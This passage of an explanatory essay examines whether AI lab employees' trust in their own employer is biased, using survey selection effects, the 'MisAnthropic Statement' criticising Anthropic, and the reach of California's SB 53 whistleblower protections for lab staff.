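
A survey would find doubts among 19 percent of current staff and 68 percent of former staff. The first figure would suggest that working at the lab had reassured people, although nobody changed their mind, and the second would make the lab look terrible. In this example 78 percent of hires stay for two years, close to SignalFire's estimates for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so even a lab with good retention could have a large gap between current and former staff.

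Movement between labs makes it harder to tell whether identification biases employees' views of their employer. When people who distrust OpenAI move to Anthropic, average confidence in the employer rises at both companies, because OpenAI loses critics and Anthropic gains people who chose it for its reputation. Surveys would then find that each lab's employees trust their own lab most, as they would if identification had biased everyone. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know what people thought of each lab before they joined one.

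### "Not a safe AI company"

Outsiders have been much blunter about individual labs. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself, "yet races to build it first", and uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

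*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the center's accusations in more detail. The center alleges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it. In February 2026, the company weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more capable models, by dropping its commitments to pause development regardless of what competitors do. The center also accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

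The second charge is the most relevant to employees. Someone who joined Anthropic because it had promised to stop if its models became too dangerous now works for a company that has withdrawn part of that promise. They might conclude that Anthropic has changed, or that the promise was unrealistic while its competitors kept going. Anthropic has made responsible AI development a core part of its identity (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so if employees who identify strongly with the company decided it had changed, that would reflect badly on them too. They therefore have a reason to prefer the conclusion that the promise was unrealistic, although that conclusion may be right.

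The charge about lobbying is harder to judge. California State Assembly staff listed Anthropic as a supporter of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on advanced AI, but a company can support one bill while trying to weaken others, or support a bill after legislators have softened it.

Labs have mostly answered criticism of this kind by agreeing that the race is dangerous and saying that no company can end it alone. Amodei took this position in his September essay. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in the same week that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously. Shortly before Coxon's resignation, Anthropic had also said that it was taking action to put safety before speed when the two conflict. In these replies, the labs don't answer the critics' question of why a company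 that considers the race dangerous stays in it.

The statement's signers have their own biases. Two of them, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who now runs another AI company, could benefit if Anthropic loses its reputation. Others want AI developed as fast as possible and dislike Anthropic's calls for regulation. Some of Anthropic's critics disagree with the center about what the danger is. Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that the company has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm its current products can do.

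Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed too, although his institute's 2025 index had ranked Anthropic first. His signature is consistent with that ranking, because the safest company in a dangerous industry can still be unsafe. Employees who compare their lab only with its competitors may never consider this.

In the three open statements, current lab employees appear less often as the criticism gets closer to a particular employer.

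| Statement | What the signers criticized | Current lab employees who signed |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | The pace of the whole industry | 1,171 |
| *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | AI companies' secrecy and treatment of critics | 5, of whom 4 were anonymous |
| *The MisAnthropic Statement* | Anthropic | None listed a job at Anthropic |

This pattern could mean that employees believe AI is dangerous but trust their own employer. It could also mean that they are afraid, own shares, or think the last statement is wrong. The organizers also sought different signatories, since only *Pacing the Frontier* tried to collect signatures from as many lab employees as possible.

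### What the law protects

The Right to Warn letter objected that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried its signers were not yet illegal. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, partly addresses this by protecting some lab employees who report a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

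How much protection employees get depends on their job:

| Who | What they can report with protection |
|---|---|
| Staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks and violations of the law |
| Other employees | Violations of the law |
| Contractors | Not covered by the law's whistleblower provisions |

Under SB 53, critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025). The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law also requires large developers to tell the truth about catastrophic risks from their models, so any employee can report a seriously misleading safety claim as a violation.

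For the staff in the first row, companies must provide an anonymous internal channel. According to Tech Policy Press, the company has to update the person who made the report every month, and its officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least every quarter, unless the report accuses them personally. An advocate who had wanted broader protections complained to the San Francisco Public Press that the final law covers only certain people and certain kinds of threats. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch also find the protections insufficient as written, but think the state could improve them by how it interprets the law.

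Coxon's case shows how narrow whistleblower laws are. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so he was probably not among the staff who can report catastrophic risks. He also had no incident or violation to report. He thought the company was taking part in something reckless, and no whistleblower law gives employees a way to report that.

Other protections are newer or still proposals. Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections* lists provisions of the European Union's AI Act that apply from August 2026 and a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 that would protect AI whistleblowers nationally.

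These measures all address silence about risks and leave sincere misjudgments uncorrected. SB 53 exempts false or misleading statements about risk if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. It would be unfair to fine people for honest errors. But if loyalty leads a lab's managers to overrate its safety, and their error is reasonable, they have broken no rule and their employees have no violation to report.

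The internal channel could still change some beliefs indirectly. Directors who see every report each quarter may learn about problems that managers would have softened or left out. From 2027, California's attorney general will also publish an anonymized yearly summary of employees' reports under the law, according to PolicyRisk. A summary with few reports will be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the labs are safe, that employees are afraid to report, or that employees think there is nothing to report.
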